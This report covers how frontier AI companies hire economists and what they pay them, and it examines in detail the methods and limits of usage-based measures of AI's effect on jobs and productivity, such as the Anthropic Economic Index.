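# Economists at frontier AI companies: their work, how they are hired, and how independent they are

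## Who employs economists at AI companies, and how they are hired

Frontier AI companies (or labs), which make the most capable general AI models, employ economists to study how AI affects jobs, wages and growth. This report focuses mainly on Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm. Their economists can study records of how people use these systems, which few outsiders see, and they write for governments and businesses as much as for other economists. Their work also reaches the press. When Google released a report in July 2026 that found AI was helping workers, not replacing them, major news outlets repeated the conclusion in their headlines (Tiku, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, The Washington Post, 2026).

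Technology companies were hiring economists long before frontier AI companies were, mostly for different work. Athey and Luca (2019) wrote in *Economists (and Economics) in Tech Companies* that hundreds of economists with PhDs had joined the sector in the previous five years, to work on problems such as platform design, strategy, pricing and policy. Typical questions are what a taxi app should charge on a wet Friday night, or how an online marketplace should rank its sellers. The answer goes to a manager, and the company can test it against its own sales within weeks. An economist who asks whether AI will lower paralegals' wages is studying the whole economy, writes mostly for readers outside the company, and can't use the company's sales to test the answer.

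The older kind of work continues, though. In November 2026 the Anthropic team's web page, *Economics*, listed research for the public: an index of which physical tasks robots can do, a study of how scientists use Claude, and an experiment in which copies of Claude traded in a miniature market. Anthropic also wants its economists to help run the company. The June 2026 version of its job posting *Research Economist, Economic Research* includes the duty of building statistical tools to judge the economic consequences of the company's "own compute, product, and pricing decisions". An apparently older version doesn't include this duty and mentions product decisions only in general terms.

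Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, told a Harvard audience in September 2026 that he wanted to help the company understand the trade-offs between public benefit and commercial interest in its decisions, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). For instance, his team is trying to find out whether Anthropic can steer its technology towards complementing workers instead of displacing them. McCrory said he did not know whether that was possible.

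### The hiring since 2024

OpenAI named Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji its first chief economist on 22 October 2024 and asked him to lead research on growth and job creation, the economic effects of building data centres and other AI infrastructure, and longer-term labour market trends (OpenAI, 2024). Chatterji was a professor of business and public policy at Duke University who had published more than 30 peer-reviewed articles. He had also spent much of his career in government, where he coordinated the $52 billion CHIPS and Science Act for the Biden White House and served as chief economist of the US Department of Commerce.

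Anthropic built its economics team around data on how people use Claude across occupations and places, which it has published since February 2025 in a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index. McCrory and Maxim Massenkoff are among the team's regular authors, and by October 2026 they were also writing with Nathan Wilmers and Regina Catipon.

In January 2026, Google DeepMind was looking for a "Chief AGI Economist" in London, Business Today reported in *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026). AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The economist would study what remains scarce once such systems exist, and who holds power and resources. By 7 March, the company was advertising nearly the same job under a more modest title in *Director AGI Economics* (2026).

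Between May and late July 2026, Tiku reported, Google and Anthropic hired three well-known academic economists who work on AI and jobs. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago went to Google, and Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia went to Anthropic. All three were on leave from their universities, and Chatterji was still on leave from Duke nearly two years after his appointment. Jones also joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI in July, as an independent expert and not on the company's behalf, according to Anthropic. Korinek soon began working on the company's forecasts and is the first author of the technical report behind Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an interactive model of the US economy in 2030.

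Leave of this kind is an old arrangement in AI research, where companies let established academics keep a part-time university post. Professors disagree about whether it is becoming rarer. In Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), Bari of New York University blamed fierce competition for talent for a decline in joint appointments among computer scientists, while other professors saw no change. The prominent economists at AI companies, however, have so far usually joined on leave from their universities.

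### Routes in

Most people who want this work do not have a professorship to take leave from. For them, job postings are the best guide, and the postings differ more than their titles suggest.

OpenAI's *Economist* role, listed in San Francisco in July 2026, is the closest to a junior post. It is for people with up to five years of professional experience after the PhD, who will run their own data projects. OpenAI wants skills in causal inference, structural modelling or both. Causal inference methods separate what AI did to, say, a firm's hiring from what would have happened anyway. Structural modelling involves writing equations for how workers and firms make choices, estimating the unknown numbers in them from data, and using the model to work out the effect of a change that nobody has yet observed. Applicants also need SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and a statistical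 language such as Python or R.

Even for a junior role, OpenAI lists three to five years of relevant work experience among the things a successful applicant might have, so a student straight out of graduate school would be less experienced than the applicant it describes. The wider trend may not help new graduates either. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior positions make up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring.

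A year earlier, OpenAI advertised a more senior job. It wanted a *Senior Economist* who specialised in labour economics or a neighbouring field, could design surveys and handle large government datasets such as the census, and had significant experience of working with governments, philanthropies or policymakers. OpenAI placed this job in its Global Affairs department and the 2026 one in Finance. Applications for the senior job closed on 27 August 2025, according to OpenAI's listing on data.org, a site for data jobs.

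Anthropic's Research Economist post is also for experienced candidates. It requires a finished PhD and a strong record of empirical research, preferably using new data sources or the latest causal methods. The economist works on the Economic Index and on new ways to measure AI's effects. Anthropic mentions the surrogate index as one tool for this work. It combines several short-run measures to predict a long-run outcome, so an economist can estimate how a change will affect someone's earnings in ten years without waiting that long. Applicants send a writing sample, ideally their job-market paper, which is the paper new PhDs use to apply for their first jobs.

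Anthropic's *Transformative AI Research Economist, Economic Research* builds models of the whole economy under scenarios with no historical precedent, and publishes forecasts of GDP, productivity and unemployment for each. Anthropic looks for a background in macroeconomics, public finance or growth theory (the study of why output per person rises over the long run). The economist works with Python or Julia (a language for fast numerical work) and with AI coding agents. Applicants must again submit a writing sample.

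Anthropic also screens for outlook, seeking people who treat these scenarios as "live questions worth modeling rigorously, not speculation to be hedged against". The three professors hired in 2026 would easily meet this standard, since all had already published on the potential economic gains from highly advanced AI. An economist who thinks the premise is overblown is unlikely to apply or be hired. This is a sensible way to staff a modelling team, but it means the company's forecasts come from people who were inclined to take large effects seriously before they joined.

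Google DeepMind's postings show a similar preference. Its posting for a Senior AI Economist listed institutional economics, public choice theory (the economic study of political decisions), and agent-based simulation, in which many simulated people or firms follow simple rules and the researcher observes what emerges. A related June 2026 opening for a social scientist accepts a doctorate in economics but also requires at least two years' experience in machine learning or AI research (DeepMind, 2026), which few economics departments provide.

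Economists can also be hired into data science jobs, whose titles may not include the word "economist". In early December 2026, OpenAI was advertising for a senior empirical social scientist, under the title *Applied Scientist, Product Policy Research & Measurement*, to run experiments and analyse the company's usage records. The job concerns well-being, learning and trust more than wages, but it requires the skills of an applied economist: choosing what to estimate, designing the study, and testing whether the assumptions behind a causal claim hold. It can be done remotely within the United States.

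People without a track record can enter through a fellowship. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) took applications for four months of full-time research in economics and policy at the Anthropic Institute, its internal think tank, with McCrory and Massenkoff among the mentors. Fellows must be fluent in Python; experience in economics is welcome but not essential. They work mainly with public tools and outside data, so the fellowship does not give them access to the records that make the permanent jobs attractive. Between 25 and 50 per cent of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer, but the programme grew out of one for AI safety researchers, so the rate for economists may differ.

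Anthropic's newer Conceptual Reasoning Fellow role is open to several disciplines and runs from January to May 2027. Economists in the role write modelling problems with known answers, to test and improve how well Claude reasons about economics. The role pays at least $100,000 for four months, compared with roughly $62,000 over the same length of time for the Institute's fellows, who study the model's effect on the labour market.

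Some economists work with AI companies without joining their staff. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in July 2026. The trust is meant to hold the company to its mission, and its members own no equity in the company (Anthropic, 2026). In August 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, was looking for someone to start an economics laboratory. According to the foundation's *Head of Econ Lab*, the new head may choose for each project whether to hire an employee, award a grant or fellowship, engage an adviser, or commission research. Anthropic also finances outside work through a $200 million fund, which it described in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026).

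Several pay figures for these jobs circulate at once because other websites copy the postings and leave the old versions up after the companies change them, so the date of each figure matters.

| Post | Pay | Date of the figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Economist, OpenAI | $325,000–400,000 a year plus equity | Summer 2025 | Closed |
| Economist, OpenAI | $266,000–385,000 a year plus equity | July 2026 | Open in July 2026 |
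| Research Economist, Anthropic, older version | $275,000–370,000 a year | Undated, apparently early 2026 | Superseded |
| Research Economist, Anthropic | $300,000–405,000 a year | June 2026 | Open in June 2026 |
| Transformative AI Research Economist, Anthropic | $300,000–405,000 a year | May 2026 | Open in June 2026 |
| Anthropic Institute fellow, Anthropic | $3,850 a week for four months | May 2026 | Closed |
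| Conceptual Reasoning Fellow, Anthropic | $100,000–167,000 for four months | Autumn 2026 | Closed 28 October 2026 |

Anthropic sets no application deadline for its two permanent posts, so either may have closed since June. Its advertised pay ranges cover only salary. The company matches employees' donations of equity, which implies that staff hold some, but it doesn't say how much equity it offers. Both posts are in San Francisco and require at least a quarter of working time in the office. The older version of the Research Economist post listed London as a possible location.

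Job postings leave out much of what managers look for. Chatterji described some of this to Business Insider in 2026. His team had about a dozen people, including economists, data scientists, former teachers and people from government, and he planned to add more. He expects recruits to find the important questions themselves and to think about who could use the answers. They also have to tolerate a pace he called "a little insane", at which research can be out of date soon after it is finished. A German report from August, *OpenAI-Chefökonom sucht Mitarbeiter für einen Job, der sich ständig verändert* (2026), led with his remark that one has to be comfortable with being uncomfortable.

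### One paper, two postings

Suppose a doctoral student has payroll records from several hundred firms, only some of which gave their customer-service staff an AI assistant in 2024. Her job-market paper uses a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how the hiring of beginners changed at firms that introduced the assistant with how it changed over the same months at firms that did not. If hiring in the two groups was following similar trends beforehand, the difference between the two changes is an estimate of the assistant's effect.

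This paper is close to ideal for Anthropic's Research Economist post. It uses new data and a causal method to study the labour market, and the student has taken the project from idea to finished draft. The paper misses most of the criteria for the Transformative AI post. It contains no model of the whole economy and no forecast, and it studies a modest tool in one line of work rather than AI that might transform every line of work.

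She could close the gap with a second chapter that builds a growth model in which AI takes over tasks at different speeds. She would use her estimate to set how firms' hiring responds, then project wages and output under slow, moderate and very fast automation. This is close to the job itself, since Anthropic wants its modellers to tie their projections to what it observes about tasks and adoption.

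She could apply this year for the modelling post, which is open to "an exceptional candidate close to completion" of a PhD, but her existing paper suits only the other post, which calls for a completed PhD and a strong record. Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they lack some of the qualifications, and she would lose little by applying for both.

### What the job offers and what it costs

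The most obvious attraction of AI companies is pay. In early 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, advertised a job researching the economics of AI at $110,000–150,000. Anthropic's 2026 salary range starts at twice the top of that range, before any equity. Tiku observed that professors at leading universities have prestige but earn only moderate salaries by the standards of other elites. Companies can also offer stock options that may be worth a great deal.

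Economists with secure academic posts probably join AI companies for more than the pay. The companies also offer usage data that academics cannot get elsewhere, enormous computing power, and a readership. Chatterji has argued that by publishing fast his team lets policymakers and business leaders act "while the window for making decisions is still open". That speed would appeal to economists whose papers have spent years in journal review.

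Speed also leaves less time for outside checking. Anthropic wants its modellers to "ship on tight timelines and revise in public as new data arrives", so readers see the first version before much of that checking has happened. This may do little harm when the work is a count of how people use Claude, because the next edition can correct it, but a minister may already have quoted an unemployment forecast by the time it is revised.

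The company's priorities also shape what economists work on, to a degree that depends on their rank. Anthropic tells fellowship applicants that it prefers people who can take direction over people with a fixed research agenda of their own. Chatterji's recruits are supposed to find their own problems, but OpenAI still expects its economists to produce lessons for its products and organisation as well as for public policy. A professor who arrives with a reputation and a job to go back to is presumably in the strongest position to choose what to work on.

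It is uncertain how easily the others could return to academia. The best figures are for AI researchers. *Attention and money is all you need*, published by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, finds that, on average, those who leave academia for industry for good write 65 per cent fewer papers a year afterwards, while their earnings rise 63 per cent relative to those of similar people who change jobs within academia. Economists at AI companies may see a smaller drop in output, because publishing is part of what the companies hire them for. But a university hiring committee may well give a company report less weight than a journal article. That hardly matters for a professor on leave, but it is a bigger risk for a new PhD who spends four years on company reports.

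## What records of AI use show about work

The usage data that attract economists to AI companies come from private conversations, too many for any team to read. To produce statistics, a company has a model sort the conversations and publishes only the totals. Anthropic has described its method in enough detail to trace what happens to a single conversation.

### From a conversation to a statistic

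Suppose the owner of a small bakery asks Claude for a short program that adds up her staff's hours each week. The program fails, so she pastes in the error message and Claude revises the code. She pastes in a second error message, and the next version works.

The bakery conversation counts only if it is in the sample. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the first report of the Anthropic Economic Index, used one million conversations from a single week in December 2024. They came from individuals on the free and Pro plans, not from business customers. A small Claude model then classified each conversation by whether it might involve an occupational task. The bakery conversation would pass this filter, but 23 per cent of the conversations that passed had nothing to do with anyone's job. The researchers kept these because someone planning their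 own diet is still doing the kind of thing a dietitian does.

Next, Claude matches the conversation to a task in O*NET, the US government's list of the tasks that make up each occupation. The list has 19,530 tasks, too many for Claude to read at once, so the researchers first had Claude arrange them in a tree. Software turned each task description into a string of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers, and sorted the tasks into groups of about 40. Claude then proposed and named broader headings for them. The finished tree has 12 branches at the top, 474 below them and the individual tasks at the bottom. For each conversation, Claude starts at the top and picks one branch at every level. The bakery owner's conversation would probably go to information technology, then to programming and debugging, and end at a task like "modify existing software to correct errors".

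Each occupation that performs a task then gets an equal share of that task's count. If four occupations perform this task, software developers get a quarter of the count for the bakery conversation, and bakers get none of it.

Given a separate prompt, Claude classifies how the user and the AI worked together. Two of the five possible answers count as automation: "directive", where the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, and "feedback loop", where the user mostly reports what happened. The other three, "task iteration", "learning" and "validation" (asking Claude to check one's own work), count as augmentation. The bakery owner relayed error messages, so her conversation is a feedback loop and counts as automation. If she had written "good, now add a column for holidays", it would have been task iteration and counted as augmentation, so the distinction is a weak basis for claims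 about whether AI replaces people.

The sorting runs on *Clio*, a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built to keep conversations private. A model summarises each conversation without personal details, and the system groups similar summaries and discards groups that come from too few people. A model then describes each remaining group, and a final check removes any description that still reveals private information. On 19,476 invented chats whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio recovered the right category 94 per cent of the time. The Index uses O*NET tasks instead of these groups, and leaves out a task unless at least 15 conversations from five different accounts match it.

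Finally, Anthropic posts the totals for anyone to download. They include the bakery owner's use as a small part of a percentage. The March 2025 folder of Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025), on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, is about ten megabytes.

Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand for each kind of label. They judged the O*NET task acceptable in 86 per cent of cases and the label for the way of working the best one in 90.7 per cent. They also repeated the matching by assigning whole groups of similar conversations to tasks. The correlation between the two methods' results, where 1 is perfect agreement, was at least 0.95 for broad occupational categories, but the lowest figure was 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. O*NET contains many nearly identical tasks, and Claude may pick any of them. The finding that 37 per cent of conversations involved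 computer and mathematical work is therefore solid, but a percentage for one particular task deserves little weight.

The most quoted result from the first report is that about 36 per cent of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4 per cent in at least three-quarters. A task counted as having AI use if it appeared in as few as 15 conversations in a million. The 36 per cent figure later rose to 49 per cent, but Anthropic calculated this by pooling all its samples, and adding samples this way can never lower the figure.

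### The series so far

A second release in March 2025 added data on finer groupings of requests, a smaller addition than any of the other reports made. The June 2026 report was still the newest at the start of December. Anthropic had last updated the Index's page on 26 June, and its economics page featured other kinds of study.

| Report | Data from | What it added | Automation and augmentation on Claude.ai |
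|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 to January 2025 | Tasks, occupations, ways of working | 41% and 56% |
| September 2025 | August 2025 | Countries, US states, business use | 49% and 47% |
| January 2026 | November 2025 | "Economic primitives" | 45% and 52% |
| March 2026 | February 2026 | Choice of model, experienced users | Augmentation up slightly |
| June 2026 | Spring 2026 | Hourly data, types of output, a user survey | No overall split in the main text |

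The first report actually gave 43 and 57 per cent, apparently because it left out conversations that fitted neither label.

Automation, in which people hand work over to AI, rose during 2025, but the rise had partly reversed by November. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, suggested two explanations for the rise: the models had improved, or users had learned to trust them. They thought better models would put more workers at risk of displacement, while greater trust would favour workers who adapt well.

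It is hard to say how much of the reversal is real, because Anthropic keeps changing the model that labels the conversations. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August conversations with the previous model, the automation share was 45 per cent instead of 49. The share then fell by four points between August and November, and Anthropic had switched models again in between. The effects of these switches are modest, as Anthropic (2026) says, but the one measured in August was as large as the later fall.

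Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coding was shifting from the Claude.ai chat site to the API, which lets customers' own software send requests to Claude. Businesses mostly use Claude through the API, and about 77 per cent of that use was automation in August 2025. If the most automated work leaves the chat site, the remaining use will look more collaborative even if nobody has changed their habits. The API figures don't show whether habits have changed either. Automation there fell sharply in February 2026, but by then much of the traffic came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which splits a job into many small requests that are each labelled separately.

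Until June 2026 each report relied on samples of about a week, so the results also depended on the time of year. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of Claude.ai conversations between November and February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Anthropic now samples continuously, and found tax questions eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Continuous sampling should fix this problem, but the change in method is one more break in the series.

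Short trends have already misled Anthropic once. In January it estimated that use per person would even out across US states in two to five years. With three more months of data, the estimate rose to five to nine years.

### The economic primitives

Counting tasks gives a five-minute fix the same weight as a week's work. The January 2026 report tried to correct this with "economic primitives", Anthropic's term for basic measurements that Claude makes by answering set questions about each conversation. They cover how complex the task is, the skill of the user and the AI, whether the use is for work, study or personal purposes, how much Claude decides for itself (its autonomy), and whether it succeeded. Autonomy differs from automation, because someone who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French hands over the whole task but leaves Claude little to decide.

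On Claude.ai, 46 per cent of conversations were for work. Claude rated its own work as successful in 67 per cent of all conversations there, compared with 49 per cent of API requests. People on the chat site can correct Claude and try again, which may explain the difference.

The primitives change which jobs look affected. People used Claude for only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but one of them, typing in data from documents, takes up most of their day, and Claude usually does it successfully. By contrast, Claude covers half of microbiologists' tasks but can't do the laboratory work that fills their time.

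Anthropic claims only that these measures point in the right direction. It compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations and dropped the questions that worked badly.

### How saved minutes become 1.8 points of growth

The best-known estimate from this work is that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of US labour productivity (output per hour worked), roughly doubling the recent rate. Anthropic published it in November 2025, based on 100,000 conversations. For each one, Claude guessed how long the task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took the user with Claude. By these guesses, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and the typical saving was about 80 per cent.

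Each task then adds to the total as follows:

gain = ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI) × the task's share of the worker's time × the occupation's share of all US wages

Computer programmers, for example, spend 23 per cent of their time writing and maintaining code, by Claude's estimate. If AI saves 80 per cent of that time, the first term is ln(90 ÷ 18) = ln 5, or 1.61. Multiplying this by 0.23 gives 0.37, equivalent to about 45 per cent more output per programmer. If programmers earned 1 per cent of all wages, they would add 0.0037 to the national total.

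Anthropic did this for every task in every occupation, entering zero for tasks that never appeared in its sample. It assumed AI would take ten years to reach the whole economy, so an annual gain of 1.8 points means that the sum was about 0.18. Dividing 0.18 by 1.61 gives 0.11, so the estimate is roughly what you would get if a ninth of all paid work, weighted by wages, went five times faster and the rest stayed the same.

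Claude often fails, so in January Anthropic multiplied each task's gain by Claude's success rate on it. Claude succeeded at about 61 per cent of software development requests, so the programmers' 0.37 would shrink to 0.23. For Claude.ai as a whole, multiplying the overall gain by the average success rate gives 1.8 × 0.67, or 1.2, which is the figure Anthropic reports. The same calculation for the API gives 1.8 × 0.49, or 0.9. Anthropic's task-by-task sum came to 1.0, presumably because Claude does a little better on the tasks that carry the most weight. Even these adjusted figures may be too high, because they count a failure as no gain, when in practice people lose time making the attempt and noticing that it went wrong.

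The formula also assumes that people still divide their time as before, so the programmer spends 23 per cent of the week on code and produces five times as much of it. An employer may have no use for that much code if testing and meetings take just as long. When Anthropic assumed that slow tasks hold back fast ones, the estimate fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points. Accounting for failures as well, it was 0.8 for Claude.ai and 0.6 for the API. When Anthropic instead assumed that workers shift towards the tasks AI speeds up most, the estimate rose to between 2.2 and 2.6 points, without accounting for failures.

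A footnote in the January report probably matters more than any of this. The new sample was ten times larger, so it included many more rare tasks, each of which adds to the total. Counting them all gave roughly 5 percentage points a year. Anthropic counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations, and it chose that cut-off because it reproduced the earlier 1.8, so the second estimate doesn't confirm the first. The result depends heavily on the cut-off, and no choice is obviously right.

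The time savings are doubtful too. Claude's estimates of how long 1,000 real software tasks had taken ranked the tasks nearly as well as the developers' own estimates did (a rank correlation of 0.44 against 0.50), but they were too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. That test covered only the time without AI. Claude also has no record of what a user does after closing the chat, such as checking and rewriting. Randomised trials, mostly with older models, have found savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 per cent, and in one case a loss. Using 40 per cent instead of 80 in the formula lowers the result from 1.8 points to about 0.6.

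Better models would move the estimate in the opposite direction. Anthropic's estimate holds AI's abilities at their late-2025 level for the whole decade, but they have already improved well beyond that. Anthropic called the estimate an exercise, not a prediction, and it should be read that way.

### Other companies' users

OpenAI's records show a different pattern of use. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used a model to classify about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. By the end of that period, more than 70 per cent of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. Writing was the main use at work, and about two-thirds of writing requests were for changes to text the user had supplied. Programming made up only about 4 per cent of all messages.

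Mostly coding-related tasks made up 34 per cent of use on Claude.ai in November 2025. Part of the gap arises because the Index first screened out conversations with no link to an occupation. But Tamkin and colleagues, who applied no such screen, still put coding at 15 to 25 per cent. Claude has more programmers among its customers. Anyone who took either company's users for the workforce would get the wrong idea of which jobs AI is reaching, and the error would differ depending on the company.

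The companies also sort conversations differently. OpenAI separates "asking" from "doing", and these categories don't match augmentation and automation, so the two sets of figures can't be averaged to get a more representative result.

### From use to jobs

Pamela Mishkin, a former research lead at OpenAI, has pointed out that usage data cannot show whether a worker is about to be replaced. A paralegal might have Claude summarise fifty documents a week. Her conversations would look the same whether her firm took on more cases as a result or decided not to fill its next vacancy. If the firm later replaced her with software that calls Claude directly, her chats would stop and the firm's API requests would rise, which in the Index would look like work moving from one product to another. Headlines about Google's July 2026 usage report said that AI was helping workers, not replacing them. Usage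 records can support the claim that AI was helping workers, but not the claim that it wasn't replacing them.

Anthropic usually doesn't know who is asking either, so it infers an occupation from the task. A baker who asks for help with code is therefore counted partly as a software developer. The error can be large. In the survey Anthropic ran alongside the June 2026 report, 23 per cent of respondents were managers, while management tasks made up 4 per cent of sessions. Anthropic says this is because managers use Claude for things other than managing. They may be doing work they would once have given to someone else, which would matter a good deal for jobs, but the task counts can't show whether they are.

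The success rates also have a weakness, because Claude judges its own work from the transcript alone. A transcript may show that a user said thanks, but not that the program crashed the next morning. Users also choose which tasks to bring to Claude. Anthropic points out that if they avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the success rate will overstate what the model can do. The rate could even fall after a better model is released, if people start trying harder tasks.

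Records of AI use don't include work done without the AI. One way around this is to compare use with working time, as Anthropic did in its November 2026 study of scientists. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, data analysis made up 33.7 per cent of the scientists' Claude sessions but an estimated 27.6 per cent of their working time. The scientists rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis.

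Usage data are better at testing forecasts of where AI would spread. An influential 2023 study co-authored by Mishkin estimated each occupation's theoretical exposure, the share of its tasks that a language model could do or speed up. Handa and colleagues found that real use broadly followed the study's predictions, with heavy use in software and writing, but was lower than predicted in healthcare and higher in science. Evidently, a model's ability to do a task isn't enough to get people to use it, which studying the model alone would not have shown.

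Records of AI use also show changes quickly. Office and administrative work rose by three percentage points to 13 per cent of API use between August and November 2025, as businesses handed over email, invoices and scheduling. By February 2026, the share of API use for finding sales leads and drafting cold emails had at least doubled. Official job statistics would take far longer to show either change, if they showed it at all. Early data help people decide which occupations to watch, and because the data are open, outside economists can compare them with employment records to see whether anything has changed for the people in those jobs.

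## What surveys, job statistics and economic models add

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory scored each occupation by how much of its work people already do with Claude. They then checked whether workers in high-scoring occupations were losing jobs or struggling to find them.

### From tasks to unemployment

The score is called observed exposure. A task counts towards the score only if a language model could in theory make the task at least twice as fast and Claude's records contain enough work-related use for it. Automated use gets full weight and augmented use gets half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

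Suppose a claims clerk at an insurer spends 40 per cent of her week entering data from forms, 30 per cent writing to customers and 30 per cent on the phone. If people fully automate the data entry with Claude, use it as an assistant for the letters and don't use it for the calls, her occupation scores 40 + 15 + 0 = 55 per cent, because assisted work counts for half.

Computer programmers have the highest score, 75 per cent. Computing and mathematical jobs as a group score 33 per cent, although a language model could in theory speed up 94 per cent of their tasks. Three in ten workers are in jobs that score zero, such as cooks, bartenders and lifeguards.

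Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households, to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and among those who score zero. The gap between the two groups has hardly changed since ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

This result rules out mass unemployment among exposed workers, but not smaller job losses. The economists estimate that they could detect a rise of about one percentage point in exposed workers' unemployment relative to the comparison group. A white-collar version of the 2007–09 recession, which doubled US unemployment, would therefore show up clearly. But a quarter of the US workforce is around 40 million people, so a few hundred thousand could lose their jobs without the test detecting it. The exposed workers also earn 47 per cent more on average and are almost four times as likely to have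 a graduate degree, so other changes in the economy could affect the two groups differently and hide or imitate an effect of AI.

Unemployment figures also miss some kinds of harm. If a claims clerk retires and her insurer doesn't replace her, nobody becomes unemployed. The graduate who would have got the job may stay at university or work in a shop. Massenkoff and McCrory also measured how often people aged 22 to 25 start new jobs. In unexposed occupations the rate held steady at about 2 per cent a month, while in the most exposed ones it fell by about half a percentage point from 2024. The drop in exposed occupations averaged 14 per cent since ChatGPT's release, which is only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 saw no such drop. The chart of this result was first published with the two groups' labels reversed, and Anthropic corrected it on 8 March, according to TechInformed.

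In April 2026, OpenAI also sorted more than 900 occupations into groups by what AI might do to them. Like usage data, the groups can help people decide which jobs to watch, but they don't predict how many will disappear.

### Payroll records and young workers

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from outside the companies. *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. The paper was first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. Its sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, enough to follow 22-to-25-year-olds in particular occupations.

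Overall employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89/110 = 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that AI has cost a fifth of these young people their jobs. Most of the adjustment came through reduced hiring, not through people leaving or being dismissed.

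Measured the same way, the shortfall grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. The first version of the study reported 13 per cent, but that figure adjusted for events at individual firms and the new one does not, so comparing the two overstates the growth.

The evidence that AI caused the gap is mixed. The gap remains when the economists exclude technology firms and computing jobs, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which weakens the theory that expensive borrowing caused it. But it shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of it appeared before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. The economists call their results descriptive, not causal.

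They also found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. This finding is the study's most direct link to AI, but it relies on the Anthropic Economic Index's shaky distinction between automation and augmentation. The 19 per cent figure doesn't have this problem because it uses ratings of theoretical exposure.

### Asking workers and managers

Neither payroll records nor household surveys reveal why a company didn't hire someone. Anthropic has tried asking.

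Anthropic launched the Economic Index Survey in April 2026 to learn how people think AI is changing their work and whether using it shapes what they expect, according to its June report. Anthropic could link the answers of about 9,700 respondents to their use of Claude, so it can compare heavy and light users, which an ordinary opinion poll cannot do. But everyone in the group uses Claude, and people in computing and management are heavily over-represented, so the results are weak evidence about the average worker.

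In a separate study of its users, Anthropic found that the share who saw a threat to their job rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10 points of observed exposure. At that rate, programmers would be about 10 points more likely than bartenders to feel threatened. People seem to know roughly where AI is being used, though their worry doesn't show that jobs are disappearing.

Managers know more about hiring decisions. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists carried out 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), the companies were all in the United States and included law firms, hedge funds, manufacturers and trucking firms, and the researchers chose them for variety rather than to represent the economy.

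In Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026), two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described eliminating a job that someone held. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 per cent. Another decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query the company's data themselves.

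Nine companies also cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. Faisal adds that offshore contractors were among the first affected. American job statistics would not include those losses because the workers live in other countries.

Huxiu also reports that among uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55 per cent raised the company's output, 19 per cent cut costs and 7 per cent directly helped workers. One executive found that employees were reluctant to say how much time AI saved them because they wanted to keep the ten hours a week for walking their dogs. If that is common, managers' estimates of time saved will be too low.

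The interviews are limited because nobody has a record of the people a company would have hired without AI. One start-up told the researchers that it would otherwise need four times as many staff, but there is no way to check this. Managers who have just paid for an AI system also have a reason to believe that it saves them money.

The financial services firm Ramp studied more than 21,000 US firms and found that the heaviest spenders on AI increased their staff by 10 per cent over two years and their entry-level hiring by 12 per cent, Fortune reported in August 2026. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because growing firms have more money to spend on AI. The finding is also compatible with Anthropic's interviews. If a company planned to grow by 20 per cent but AI meant it needed only 10 per cent more people, it would be a growing employer in Ramp's data and one that is hiring less in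 Anthropic's interviews.

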